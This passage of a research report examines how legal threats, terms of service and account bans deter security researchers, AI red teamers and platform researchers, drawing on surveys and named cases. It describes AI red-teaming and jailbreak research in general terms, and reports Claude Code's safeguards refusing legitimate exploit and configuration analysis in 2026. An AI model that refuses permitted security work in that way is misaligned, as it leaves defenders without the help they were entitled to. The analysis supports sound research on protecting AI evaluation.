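The ranking is weaker evidence about what stops research. It reflects how often participants mentioned each area of law, and a researcher who breaches some contract in every project will mention contracts often, even if they fear prison far more and mention it only once. Many of the 130 projects and incidents also date from before *Van Buren*. Because the ranking covers areas of law, it does not show how much researchers fear an account ban.

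Participants were also unsure whether recent improvements would last, since many depend on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance. A later administration could withdraw the 2022 policy, for example, so a researcher planning a three-year project might reasonably give it less weight than a statute.

CDT's interviews provide more direct evidence of how researchers respond to terms of service and license agreements. Some avoided any product that required accepting one, because they believed a violation could lead to prosecution under the CFAA. Others thought such agreements were unenforceable and proceeded with their research, according to Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is*.

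The researchers who stayed away feared the contract because they thought breaching it could be a crime. That fear was reasonable in 2018, when courts disagreed about whether it was. It is less reasonable now, and some of these researchers may since have started testing products they used to avoid. Those who went ahead were too confident, because courts are reluctant to enforce such terms but may still do so. The two groups may have differed more in their beliefs about the law than in their courage.

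Nearly half of the participants considered the DMCA a significant legal risk. Most of those who mentioned it were sure they could tell when a project would involve the law, but few were confident about what they could lawfully do once it did. This uncertainty gives researchers a reason to avoid such projects, even legal ones. At least one participant said it had a chilling effect on whether they considered such work.

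New America's Open Technology Institute (OTI), a policy group, has given a similar account of its own choices. OTI examined apps and connected devices for privacy problems, using many of the methods that security researchers use to find flaws. In *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime*, it reports that concern about penalties under the CFAA and DMCA limited which products it tested and which findings it published. It was particularly concerned that many products' terms threatened to sue violators or refer them for prosecution. Like CDT, OTI was arguing for reform, but it was describing its own decisions and linked them to the wording of terms of service, which few other accounts do.

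### How researchers come to stockpile flaws

Stockpiling here means finding a security flaw and not disclosing it for fear of legal consequences. Researchers sometimes find flaws by accident, and at this stage the company often does not know that anyone has been looking.

The researcher then has to decide whether to report the flaw. A useful report explains how to reproduce it, which can amount to a signed admission of breaking the terms. CDT found that nearly every documented case of a researcher being treated badly over their work involved disclosure. The legal risk therefore rises sharply after most of the work is done. By then the researcher has already spent the time and money, so the ordinary cost C no longer counts, and disclosing the flaw is worthwhile only if its value exceeds the expected loss from a ban or a legal claim. A researcher who thought the study was worth doing may still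 decide not to report the result.

If a researcher stays silent about a flaw, the company doesn't learn of it, and users remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. A researcher who does this repeatedly accumulates a collection of unreported flaws. Pisaniello and colleagues warn that the collection makes its owner a target for hacking, bribery and coercion. An attacker who obtains it gets the flaws without having to find them.

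According to disclose.io, buyers approached three participants, who couldn't always identify them. One participant described a mysterious person who offered a large sum for their stockpile of flaws and their silence. Buyers want silence because a flaw loses much of its value once the company fixes it. The researcher refused but admitted considering the offer, since the money would have been enough to move their whole family to a better neighborhood.

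disclose.io concludes that stockpiling is happening "at scale", but three offers among 36 specially recruited people cannot show that. Very few researchers in the NTIA survey said they usually kept flaws to themselves. On the other hand, anyone who had accepted such an offer would have good reason not to tell an interviewer, even anonymously, so the interviews could easily miss the worst cases. The harm from a stockpiled flaw also depends on how soon someone else finds it.

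Some researchers avoid publishing flaws without stockpiling them. Among CDT's participants, some reported flaws through intermediaries, and others never disclosed them publicly. A company that learns of a flaw privately can still fix it, but other researchers and the public may never know the flaw existed.

### Lawyers, universities and employers

Researchers who hired their own lawyers reported overwhelmingly positive experiences, according to disclose.io's summary. The lawyers reviewed drafts and handled communication with companies, and sometimes their involvement alone ended a threat. One told Park and Thomas that once a lawyer appeared and said, in effect, "I don't think so, buddy," the company often went away.

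That account of lawyers' usefulness comes from a lawyer, but it is plausible, because a weak threat works best on someone who cannot tell that it is weak. The size of the lawyers' effect is less clear, because researchers who can afford a lawyer, or whose case a lawyer agrees to take, may have been in a stronger position from the start. The same problem affects the 2026 survey by Doe and Whittaker, in which 73% of those who had received a legal threat consulted a lawyer and most did not retract or change their work.

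Some participants hesitated to involve lawyers, worrying that they would slow the work down or say no. A lawyer asked to remove every risk may have little choice but to say no. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024), a guide to collecting data from websites automatically, warns that researchers will almost never be able to eliminate legal risk without impeding their research. Xiao and colleagues argue that lawyers should manage risk instead of trying to eliminate it. They think a lawyer and a researcher can reasonably go ahead because the terms may be unenforceable, the company is unlikely to enforce them, or the research is worth the possible consequences.

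Participants' experiences with university lawyers varied widely but were more often negative than positive. Some universities protected their researchers against cease-and-desist letters or in litigation. In other cases, participants felt that their university's lawyers had undermined them. Several had learned from bad experiences that a university's lawyers represent the university, whose interests can differ from the researcher's. *Web Scraping for Research* gives the same warning and suggests that researchers who face acute risk may want an outside lawyer.

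*The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) argues that university legal departments typically prohibit data collection that might turn out to be unlawful because they have no incentive to approve it. It also argues that tenured researchers usually have the legal department's support, while early-career researchers often do not. A junior researcher's income, and sometimes a residence permit, may depend on getting the next contract, so a dispute with a large company could end their career. One proposed solution is for tenured researchers to do the risky audits. The paper objects that white men and other privileged scholars are overrepresented among tenured researchers, so the field would lose other people's perspectives. These arguments are drawn from experience in the field, and the paper does not count how many researchers abandoned projects.

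Participants who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry. Because the same people judged both settings, this comparison is more informative than one between separate groups. The difference may still reflect the kind of work companies take on, such as testing a product at its maker's request. Employers also have their own reasons to avoid disputes, as some of Doe and Whittaker's respondents found, and they can protect researchers by dropping the research.

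### Researchers who carried on

Many participants persisted despite the risk, and they most often described their research as a public service. They wanted to make widely used technology more secure and help the public understand systems that affect people's lives. Some felt a duty to report flaws, even ones they had found by accident, because the flaws could cause harm if nobody fixed them.

Others had a more practical reason. One participant pointed out that real attackers ignore terms of service, so a researcher who obeys every term may never find what an attacker would find. Another thought a career in security was impossible without some risk, because "there's just not enough legal certainty." Researchers who think this way accept legal risk as a normal part of the job, but may still abandon a project when the risk becomes too high.

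Some researchers are undeterred partly because they hardly consider the law. Xiao and colleagues report that many academics either ignore legal risk or assume that their institutional review board (IRB), the committee that checks the ethics of research on people, has dealt with it. That assumption is often wrong. *Web Scraping for Research* explains that an IRB's legal role is limited to the rules on human subjects, so it would not normally check whether a study breaks a website's terms. Better legal education could make some of these academics more cautious.

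Security researchers who worry least about legal risk are unlikely to have answered Park's request for people with experience of it, so the interviews probably leave out many of them. But the request would also have suited researchers who had been through several disputes and kept working, and they may be unusually persistent. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

Researchers who carried on usually took precautions. CDT's participants described rules they set for themselves, such as not taking information from other people's computers without authorization. When they scanned networks, they added a message that identified them and explained the purpose of the scan, and they collected little or no data from the computers they reached. Their motives included legal caution, protecting third parties and preserving their reputations. Ethical concerns alone led some to reject a project or keep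 a tool private, so even a perfect safe harbor would not recover all the work that researchers set aside.

Park and Thomas's participants recommended thinking about legal risk early, using public data, collecting as little of it as possible, and telling their institution about the work before any dispute. Some published anonymously or reported flaws through an intermediary. Most of these steps have little effect on the findings, but other precautions change what a researcher can study. Some participants avoided contracts, for instance, which rules out studying any product that requires an account. Xiao and colleagues point out that a company's consent would remove most of the legal risk, but warn that the company may then try to steer the research.

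## What AI evaluators say they avoided, delayed or hid

There is much less evidence of deterrence among AI evaluators than among security researchers. There appears to be no representative survey of whether terms of service have changed evaluators' work. Most claims about them trace back to one March 2024 paper, which called on AI companies to protect this kind of research. A few people have also described what they did after a company suspended their account or blocked their requests.

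### The 2024 safe harbor paper

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Its 23 authors had experience in red teaming, privacy, security and law. To explain why these promises were needed, they listed six themes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues who test generative AI.

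According to the paper, many researchers delay their work until they have seen someone else go first, and then stick to similar methods. If so, a company that bans one early researcher may stop several others it has never dealt with. Following precedent in this way fits Penney's account of chilling effects as conformity.

Evaluators who are unsure what they may publish might show a finding only to a small group, such as close personal contacts. According to the paper, this makes the research harder to reproduce and delays disclosure, especially of the most sensitive findings.

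The paper also describes an incentive to choose milder tests. An evaluator might try fairly benign prompts instead of dangerous ones, or study a model's text but not its images or its use of other software. The published research would then cover minor failures better than serious ones.

The paper states as fact that many researchers wait for others, but says only that researchers "might choose" milder tests. It gives no numbers for any theme, so readers can't tell whether a theme reflects the experience of two people or twenty.

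Longpre and colleagues call their sample imperfect. It consists of people who chose to do safety research and leaves out those who chose not to, lacked access to the systems, or were deterred by legal uncertainty. This would make the paper understate deterrence. The paper could also overstate it, because the authors were arguing for a safe harbor and colleagues who discuss a shared problem may come to describe it in the same way. Several authors had published studies of how to get past models' safeguards, which they cite to show that such research is useful, so the pressure they described had not stopped them, at least in those cases.

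Evaluators also have reasons other than fear of a penalty for some of this behavior. Longpre and colleagues count discouragement from "uncertain norms" as a chilling effect, so their definition covers more than that fear. An evaluator who gets a model to give instructions for a weapon may tell only a few colleagues because the details could help a criminal. A safe harbor would not change that decision, and probably should not.

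Researchers sometimes publish flaws even when the norms for disclosing them are unclear. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind spoke about extracting personal information and parts of a production model from AI systems. Carlini said that it was often unclear whom to tell about a flaw, and that the usual procedure was to write a paper and put it online. But a scientist at a large AI company probably has less to fear than a doctoral student with the same finding.

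### Which models evaluators chose

Longpre and colleagues report, from their experience and discussions, that most of this research concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's open-weight models, such as Llama 2. They write that Llama 2 was popular partly because researchers could test it without putting an account at risk.

Llama 2 had other advantages, however. The paper says elsewhere that rigorous research often requires access to a model's internal values and a version that does not change during the study. Companies with closed models rarely provide both. An evaluator might therefore have picked Llama 2 even if no company had ever banned anyone. To separate the two motives, someone would have to ask evaluators which model they would have tested if every company had promised not to suspend them.

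The popularity of OpenAI's models among evaluators is harder to reconcile with strong deterrence. OpenAI's terms prohibited much of this work, yet evaluators concentrated on its models because they were capable, widely used and easy for a program to query through an API. Longpre and colleagues write that many researchers hesitated to red team OpenAI's models, but that the company's enforcement was often lax.

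Hesitation can make sense even when enforcement is lax, because the decision rule given earlier also includes how much a ban would harm the researcher. In a post for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, some of the same authors argue that the risk of losing access may dissuade researchers who need the account for other work, even without any legal threat. Lax enforcement is also hard to rely on, because a researcher who has seen ten colleagues escape a ban does not know why they escaped.

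Longpre and colleagues know of accounts suspended during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney, which makes an image generator. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, which is reasonable, but it means nobody else can check what the researchers had done, whether they got their accounts back, or whether they gave up the work. The wish for anonymity is also a small piece of evidence, since it suggests that some researchers still feared consequences.

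### What Southen and Boucher did next

Reid Southen, a visual artist who has worked on major films, is the exception to this anonymity. He found that Midjourney would produce images nearly identical to film frames. Marcus and Southen report in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that the company banned him after he published his first results. He opened two more accounts to complete the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. Southen told VentureBeat that the first ban came within eight hours of his investigation and posts, and that the three bans had cost him nearly $300.

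The bans did not end the investigation. Southen and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, found hundreds of examples of recognizable characters in two weeks of tests. They also tested an OpenAI image generator, published their article, and urged readers to consider other services unless Midjourney withdrew its policies. Southen later co-wrote the safe harbor paper with 22 others. His case is good evidence that a company may ban a critic, but weak evidence that bans deter research, because he seems to have finished what he set out to do.

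Southen's position was also unusual because he was investigating a company he suspected of copying the work of artists like himself, and he had no laboratory whose other projects depended on the account. Losing a few hundred dollars was annoying but bearable. Longpre and colleagues point out that returning after a ban can be difficult, because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. A university might object to its staff opening replacement accounts at all.

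Around the time of the first bans, Midjourney also appears to have added a clause to its terms saying that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights through the service could face legal action or a permanent ban. Marcus and Southen feared that the clause would discourage red teaming, and Longpre and colleagues describe it as a deterrent to copyright research. Neither work identifies anyone who dropped a study because of it.

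Tim Boucher's *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming* gives a clearer example of work that stopped. Boucher, who works on online trust and safety, had found a safety flaw in a major image generator. The company had no bug bounty, disclosure program or private channel for such reports, so Boucher published the findings online, knowing that this might cause trouble under the terms of service. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the flaw and wrote about it. The company immediately suspended Boucher's account, without explanation or the possibility of appeal.

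Boucher then decided not to open a second account to test whether the company had fixed the flaw. The evidence on AI evaluators rarely includes a named person describing a specific test they did not run. A second journalist checked after the suspension and found that the problem remained, which partly made up for the missing test. Boucher also felt "extremely reluctant" to begin similar investigations on that service or any other. It is harder to tell what research was lost to this reluctance, because Boucher did not describe any particular study.

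Boucher's main stated reason for not returning was DMCA section 1201, because opening another account might count as circumventing the suspension. Boucher had known about the terms of service and published anyway, but added that knowing about the section 1201 risk earlier would have prevented the original publication. This suggests that Boucher found copyright law more frightening than the contract, although the legal worry about a second account arose only because the company had enforced its terms.

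The statement's purpose may have influenced that emphasis. Boucher wrote it for the U.S. Copyright Office with help from the Hacking Policy Council, which was seeking an exemption from section 1201 for AI red teaming (the Librarian of Congress later refused one), so it would naturally focus on that section. It also records Boucher's intentions about six months after the discovery of the flaw, and they may have changed since.

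Southen and Boucher faced much the same penalty but reacted in opposite ways. One difference between them was how much legal risk they saw in returning with a second account. If that explains their reactions, a company could have reassured Boucher by promising not to sue over a second account, while Southen would mainly have wanted his subscription back.

### Reports that rest on the same discussions

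Several later reports repeat the claim that AI companies' terms have a chilling effect, but their support for it comes mostly from the same group of researchers. The reports can therefore make it look as if more evidence has accumulated since March 2024 than actually has.

Harrington and Vermeulen wrote *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) with support from the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet. They examined the policies of six AI companies and interviewed outside researchers, mainly in March and April 2024. They reviewed the policies independently. For instance, they could not confirm that Midjourney had an appeals process, although Longpre and colleagues had listed one.

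Harrington and Vermeulen's evidence about researchers' fear is less independent. They cite Longpre and colleagues for the suspensions at four companies. They also say that researchers feel some unease about legal retaliation, but cite the website of an open letter that accompanied the safe harbor paper rather than their own interviews. They cite an earlier study of AI auditing tools for the claim that this worry is greatest when research threatens a company's interests. They infer from the law that legal ambiguity has a chilling effect, and do not describe studies that researchers abandoned. Their own impression is that companies enforce their policies against few accounts.

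*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief, summarizes the argument for policymakers. All six authors also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Citing "our experiences as researchers", they state that account restrictions can make researchers reluctant to investigate certain risks. The brief describes what companies had changed since the 2024 paper, but it adds no new participants.

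*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that more than 350 leading AI researchers and advocates signed the open letter. The signatures show that support for a safe harbor extends well beyond the 23 authors, but not how many signatories had changed their own work. People could sign without having abandoned a study or even tested a commercial model.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November 2026, still cites the 2024 paper to support the statement that researchers who probe models may lose access or face legal threats. The citation is sound, since the 2024 paper does document suspensions. But AI companies, their terms and their enforcement have changed a great deal since early 2024, and discussions from that time cannot show how evaluators respond to them now.

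*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have targeted AI researchers over their work, and that some researchers were told to redact parts of their research or findings. In those cases the public lost information because someone demanded it, regardless of what the researcher feared. The paper does not name the people or companies involved, so it is unclear whether the redactions suppressed criticism or removed details that an attacker could have used.

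### Why there is no good survey

Researchers have interviewed red teamers, but mostly about subjects other than what they avoided, delayed or hid. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with those who did. The interviews covered their daily work, strategies and how they assess risk. Six of the 17 worked on AI risks inside technology companies, where employees testing their own company's model would not normally need to fear a ban. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) examines how practitioners decide what counts as a risk, and finds that they often overlook who would be harmed.

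*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) comes closer. Its interviewers set out to learn which evaluations people wanted to conduct and what prevented them, so an evaluator who feared a ban could have mentioned it. But the question was about obstacles in general, and someone short of money or staff might have talked about that instead.

A proper survey would be difficult because there is no list of AI evaluators to sample from. People who have published red teaming papers are easy to find, but they went ahead with their work. Other affected researchers may not think of themselves as evaluators. Davidson and colleagues point out that Anthropic's restrictions on deceptive techniques create uncertainty for psychologists, who often deceive participants in experiments. A psychologist who dropped such a study would probably never receive a questionnaire about red teaming.

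At the October 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger, who coordinates the Hacking Policy Council, said that real-life examples of chilled research would be very helpful in making the case for legal protection, Stanford HAI reports. The council had already worked with Boucher by then. If an organization with a strong reason to collect such cases still needed more, there may not be many. Evaluators may also have little to gain by coming forward, because publicly describing an abandoned study means admitting that they planned to break a company's terms, without a finding to show for it.

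### When AI safeguards block security researchers

In 2026, security researchers who use AI models to examine other software, rather than testing the models themselves, began to report a more immediate problem with AI companies' usage policies. Companies have added automated safeguards that refuse some cybersecurity requests.

In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had started refusing work on software flaws that it had accepted a few days before. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Tim Becker tried to resume several sessions of exploit development (writing code to show that an attacker could use a flaw) and got the same error each time. The tool could reject a simple follow-up because of material earlier in the conversation, so researchers had to restart whole sessions. Becker argued that real attackers run models on their own machines, so the safeguards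 mainly obstruct people working on defense.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), Graham Helton, who writes about red team work, describes receiving such a refusal after asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Helton then applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards and was approved within a few days. Applying caused a short delay and some loss of privacy, because the program ties offensive security research to a verified identity and organization.

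SC Media, citing The Register, reports that users made more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about Claude Code flagging apparently harmless content as usage policy violations. Some complaints concerned cybersecurity teaching materials, and others came from users with approved exemptions that the system failed to recognize. The complaints show that the safeguards flagged legitimate work, but not how often, because users who had no trouble had no reason to complain, and some who did have trouble may have switched to another tool without complaining.

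A refusal by the software differs from a chilling effect, in which researchers stop asking, for example because they fear that repeated refusals will lead to a ban. Becker and Helton were both willing to continue, but the tool stopped them, and neither account describes a chilling effect. The safeguards may still reduce the amount of research, but a promise not to punish researchers would not help someone whose request the software rejects.

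Approval also depends on whether the applicant is an individual or an organization. Anthropic lets independent researchers and bug bounty hunters apply as individuals, but only for the Defense tier of its program, which covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming reported flaws. Exploit development and authorized penetration testing (a simulated attack with the owner's consent) require a higher tier. An independent researcher who writes exploits may therefore have to join an organization, use another company's model or work without a model.

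OpenAI acknowledges that its automated monitoring may affect security professionals while it calibrates its policies and classifiers. It lets users verify their identity for riskier work. It is unknown how many researchers have applied to either company, waited for an answer, or decided that applying was not worth the trouble.

### After companies offered protection

If fear of a penalty holds evaluators back, some should start new work once a company removes the threat. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some model safety research after reading a draft of the 2024 paper. Anthropic later started a bounty for certain jailbreaks. Klyman and colleagues describe both changes but do not mention any study that began because of them.

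That silence does not show that the protections failed, because Klyman and colleagues were reviewing companies' policies, and there is no sign that they asked evaluators what had changed. The new protections were also narrow. OpenAI covered academic research on model safety only in limited cases, and an evaluator who could not tell whether a project qualified would still have had reason to hesitate.

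In January 2026, HackerOne introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard way for organizations to authorize good-faith AI testing and protect the researchers legally (HackerOne, 2026). The company says that legal ambiguity can slow such work. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Department of Justice's 2022 policy had helped security researchers feel comfortable about testing. HackerOne works with enough researchers to have some basis for this claim about changed behavior, but it has a commercial interest in making the claim, which concerns security researchers rather than AI evaluators.

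The closest thing to a trial took place before any of these changes, at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere supplied models for a public red teaming event. The organizers gave participants secure laptops and special access that protected them from bans for inappropriate prompts. The event drew 2,244 people, including researchers and members of community groups and non-profits.

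The event shows that companies can remove the threat of a ban for a defined group of testers, and that many people will take part when they do. It doesn't show how much the threat had deterred people, because participants also got free access to the models, equipment and a sociable event, and many may never have considered testing a chatbot before. A better experiment would give two similar groups of evaluators the same free access, promise only one group that its members would not be banned, and compare what each group chose to test.

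In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges similar to those of employees. This arrangement removes the risk of a ban for testing, but it may put pressure on evaluators when they publish their findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions over publication already threaten these evaluators' independence.

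*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends legal protection in the evaluation agreement, partly because legal risk may lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. It cites work from 2023 for this concern, three years before the two companies made their commitments, so the concern is a reasonable prediction rather than a report of what embedded evaluators have done. Softened conclusions would be especially hard to detect, because the evaluation would still be published and only the evaluator would know what an earlier draft had said.

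## Surveys of researchers who study online platforms

The evidence from security researchers is mostly about legal claims, but AI evaluators are more likely to lose an account or have a company change its terms. Researchers who study online platforms have experienced both, often without a lawyer's involvement. No survey of AI evaluators is available, and surveys of these platform researchers are probably the closest substitute.

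### Account bans in extremism research

People who study terrorist groups follow the groups' channels and store their propaganda, so software may struggle to tell these researchers from supporters. Aaron Zelin, who studies jihadist groups, surveyed such researchers in December 2022 (*Highly nuanced policy is very difficult to apply at scale*, 2023). He advertised the survey on Twitter and on Jihadology, his online archive of jihadist material. Of the 51 people who replied, seven were extremists trying to spoil the results. Zelin screened them out by asking for names, employers and institutional email addresses, which left 44 usable responses. About two-thirds of the 44 were academics, and 91% studied jihadism.

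Twenty-five of them (56.8%) said that a company had at some time taken down one of their accounts or content they had stored in the cloud. The question doesn't distinguish losing an entire account from losing a single file, or a brief interruption from a permanent ban. The length of the ban is especially relevant for the messaging service Telegram, which affected 14 respondents, more than any other company. Zelin attributes this to a November 2019 operation against Islamic State propaganda by Telegram and Europol, the EU's police agency, during which Telegram also banned dozens of researchers. Telegram restored Zelin's account within six hours of receiving proof of his identity, and dozens of colleagues described similar experiences. Telegram also set up a whitelist of legitimate researchers, and Zelin reports that repeat bans have not been a problem there.

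The 56.8% figure is probably too high for extremism researchers in general. The invitation said the survey was about takedowns and reached people who followed a specialist in jihadist material. Companies acted against jihadists first, so Zelin thinks researchers who study other kinds of extremism may have had less trouble.

Zelin gives no percentages for what people changed after a takedown. That evidence comes from named individuals, some of whom he interviewed because he knew they had dealt with the problem. Riccardo Valle, who studies jihadism in Afghanistan and Pakistan, lost his Facebook and Instagram accounts in 2021 and spent a month trying to recover the Facebook one. He then published less often about Islamic State propaganda in Afghanistan and stopped sharing extremist images, because he feared that Twitter, which had not yet banned him, would suspend his account. Account bans alone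 clearly had a chilling effect on what he published.

Others gave up on a particular service. WhatsApp banned Zelin four times in 2021 for following jihadist groups, and the bans grew from a couple of hours to three months. After the fourth, he deleted all the groups because following them was no longer worth the trouble. J.M. Berger removed videos from YouTube after six takedowns. Caleb Weiss and his colleagues moved to an encrypted storage service after Google deleted his main account, which held his data sheets for work. They continued their research, but Weiss found it harder to collaborate on the new service.

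The most damaging case in Zelin's study involved a direct loss rather than deterrence. Google wiped the files of the Prosecution Project, which tracks U.S. criminal cases over political violence. Its founder, Michael Loadenthal, said this set the team back five months and caused some people to quit in frustration. The loss from a ban in the decision rule given earlier could therefore range from six hours without Telegram to five months of a team's work, and a researcher who has heard of both cases can hardly know which to expect.

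### Canceled studies of X

In February 2023, Twitter told researchers it would end free academic access to its API, the interface through which a program can request data. The API had given them about 10 million tweets a month. The paid versions cost between $100 and $42,000 a month, and the cheaper ones supplied less data than researchers had received for free. In July, Twitter, by then called X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticized its content moderation.

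That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at Reuters' request. The coalition, which defends the right to study technology's effects on society, emailed its own members and several academic mailing lists, so people whose work had suffered were probably more likely to reply. Sheila Dang reported for Reuters in November 2023 that 30 projects had been canceled, 47 had stalled, and researchers had moved 27 to other platforms. Another 47 were still under way.

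The 104 affected projects may represent fewer than 104 researchers, since one person could report several. The total also overstates the number of studies lost, because the 27 projects that moved may still have produced findings, though not about X, and some of the 47 stalled projects may have resumed. Researchers planning to switch platforms most often chose Reddit, followed by TikTok and YouTube, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), a Columbia Journalism Review interview with Josephine Lukito, who helped conduct the survey.

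Coincidentally, the same number of respondents, 104 (62% of the sample), named possible legal action over their data or findings as a concern about their projects. In the interview, Lukito put the share lower, at about half or perhaps a little more. Both figures measure worry, and researchers who worry about legal action may still continue their projects.

### Legal fear or lost data?

Dang reports that most respondents said they canceled or paused their studies because of the API changes, but gives no comparable figure for fear of legal action. Samuel (2025), in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*, writes that researchers canceled, suspended or altered over 100 studies, "with most citing fear of being sued." This appears to combine two separate results, since most respondents worried about being sued but most blamed the API changes for what happened to their projects.

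The order of events also suggests that the API mattered more. Twitter announced the end of free access five months before X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, so researchers who dropped studies that spring were not responding to the lawsuit. Some researchers changed their work solely because they lost API access. Research Professional News describes a scholar of political violence named Unver, who had to replace a planned quantitative study with digital ethnography, which is slower and covers fewer people. Another researcher, who was studying how people discuss rape on X, told the coalition that legal risk and doubts about the validity of data collected without the API were both reasons for moving to a different platform.

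The two causes are hard to separate completely because losing the API increased the legal risk. A researcher who uses an API collects data with the company's permission. Without an API, the obvious alternative is scraping (collecting data from web pages automatically), which X's terms of service prohibit. In a July 2024 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the European Commission objected that X applied this prohibition even to researchers eligible for access to public data under EU law. Lukito told CJR that some researchers had considered scraping, but that Elon Musk, X's owner, was so litigious that there was a chilling effect.

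Suppose a study is worth 10 to a researcher and cost 4 with the free API. Buying the same data would now cost 30. Scraping it would cost 5 plus an expected legal loss of 6, for a total of 11. The researcher drops the study and truthfully blames the loss of the free API, but a promise not to sue over scraping would have lowered the total to 5 and made the study worthwhile. Some of the projects that respondents said the API change disrupted may have been like this. To find out how many, the coalition would have had to ask respondents what they would have done if scraping were legally safe.

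The coalition's 2025 survey of 91 researchers suggests that other obstacles are at least as common. According to Samuel, nearly nine in ten called funding their biggest challenge, and six in ten struggled to get basic data. Seven in ten reported safety concerns, but Samuel's examples include police confiscating equipment and governments using spyware, which have little to do with a platform's terms.

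### Whether researchers think breaking the terms is acceptable

Some researchers may obey terms of service because they think it is right, whatever the penalty. In *Beyond the Belmont Principles* (2016), Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab surveyed 263 people who worked with online data. They emailed about 2,800 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and also recruited through mailing lists and social media. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ignoring a website's terms of service "when necessary to collect data" averaged 2.19, which made it less acceptable than deceiving research subjects, at 2.61.

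Opinions on the terms varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.21 on a five-point scale. Given that spread and the average response, between about 6% and 28% of respondents must have agreed with the statement.

Even so, more than 28% may have found it acceptable to break a website's terms. The paper gives the wording inconsistently, describing this in one place as something researchers "should" do and in another as something permissible. A person can think it permissible without thinking that researchers should do it. Vitak and her co-authors found that academic discipline did not explain the disagreement among respondents, and they also disagreed among themselves.

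The same respondents were comfortable with scraping online forums (average 3.98), although terms of service often prohibit it. Fiesler, Beard and Keegan (2020), in *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, examined the November 2017 terms of 116 social media sites and found that 63 banned automated data collection. Some respondents may have been thinking only of sites that allow scraping. Others may not have known what the terms said, since very few people read them, as Fiesler and colleagues point out. Unread terms can't directly deter a researcher, although breaking them can still lead to a ban.

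One respondent to the 2015 survey said, "I don't release code that violates TOS (e.g. scrapers)," but did release code that used APIs. Researchers who withhold a scraper can still publish their findings, but others have to write their own scraper to check them.

These attitudes may have softened since 2015. At the time, the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, warned that the law usually prohibits violating license agreements. According to Fiesler and colleagues, many researchers took this to mean that breaking terms of service was unethical. The association removed the warning in 2018, and the *Van Buren* decision followed in 2021. Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues (2025), in *AoIR Ethics in Action*, describe a newer survey of 225 internet researchers on the appropriateness of various data collection methods, but give no figures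 on terms of service.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

Platform researchers and AI evaluators both depend on companies that can end their access. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to public data, but *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) notes that in practice the platforms still decide who gets it. AI companies likewise decide who may test their models with adjusted safeguards.

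Automated enforcement also makes the two situations similar. Zelin once sent a documentary maker some Islamic State videos through Google Drive, and by the next morning Google had sent 11 emails saying that the files violated its terms. The software could recognize the videos but not why he sent them. A classifier that flags jailbreak prompts has much the same difficulty. Good connections do not reliably solve the problem. Zelin was in touch with senior staff at WhatsApp and Facebook and still waited three months for his account. Valle, who had no institution behind him at the time, never heard back from Facebook.

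A whitelist like Telegram's would have drawbacks for AI evaluators too. Zelin's respondents suggested this remedy most often, but Meili Criezis, a doctoral candidate, warned that it would favor people with institutional affiliations. She had also felt that giving Telegram her username and number was risky. An evaluator who wants to test a company's model without alerting the company would have the same objection.

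AI companies may have more freedom than online platforms do to make exceptions for researchers. Governments have pressed platforms to remove terrorist material quickly, and a 2021 EU regulation gives them one hour to remove it after receiving an order from a national authority. Zelin argues that such deadlines leave no time for human judgment. An AI company that bans an evaluator for jailbreaking is usually enforcing its own rule and could take longer to review the case.

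The X survey is a poor guide to how many AI studies have been lost. Most respondents blamed the end of a free research API, which has no close parallel in AI evaluation because AI companies sell access to ordinary customers. Evaluators who can pay usually get access, but they run into difficulty when their testing breaks the usage policy.

AI evaluators can also turn to open-weight models, where they can often develop new jailbreaks, whereas a researcher who wants to know how a rumor spread on X can't learn that from Reddit. Fear of bans is therefore likely to stop fewer AI studies than platform studies and divert more of them to other models, which leaves the companies' own products less tested.

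Another difference is that platform researchers collect personal data. They have to consider whether the people who wrote it would consent and whether some of them are children, as *Web Scraping for Research* advises. Some of the reluctance in the 2015 survey was probably concern for users rather than respect for a company's contract. AI evaluators mostly write their own prompts and record a model's answers, so they have less reason to hesitate on anyone else's behalf. They may well find breaking a usage policy more acceptable than the average of 2.19 suggests.

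## What companies and researchers did, as against what they said

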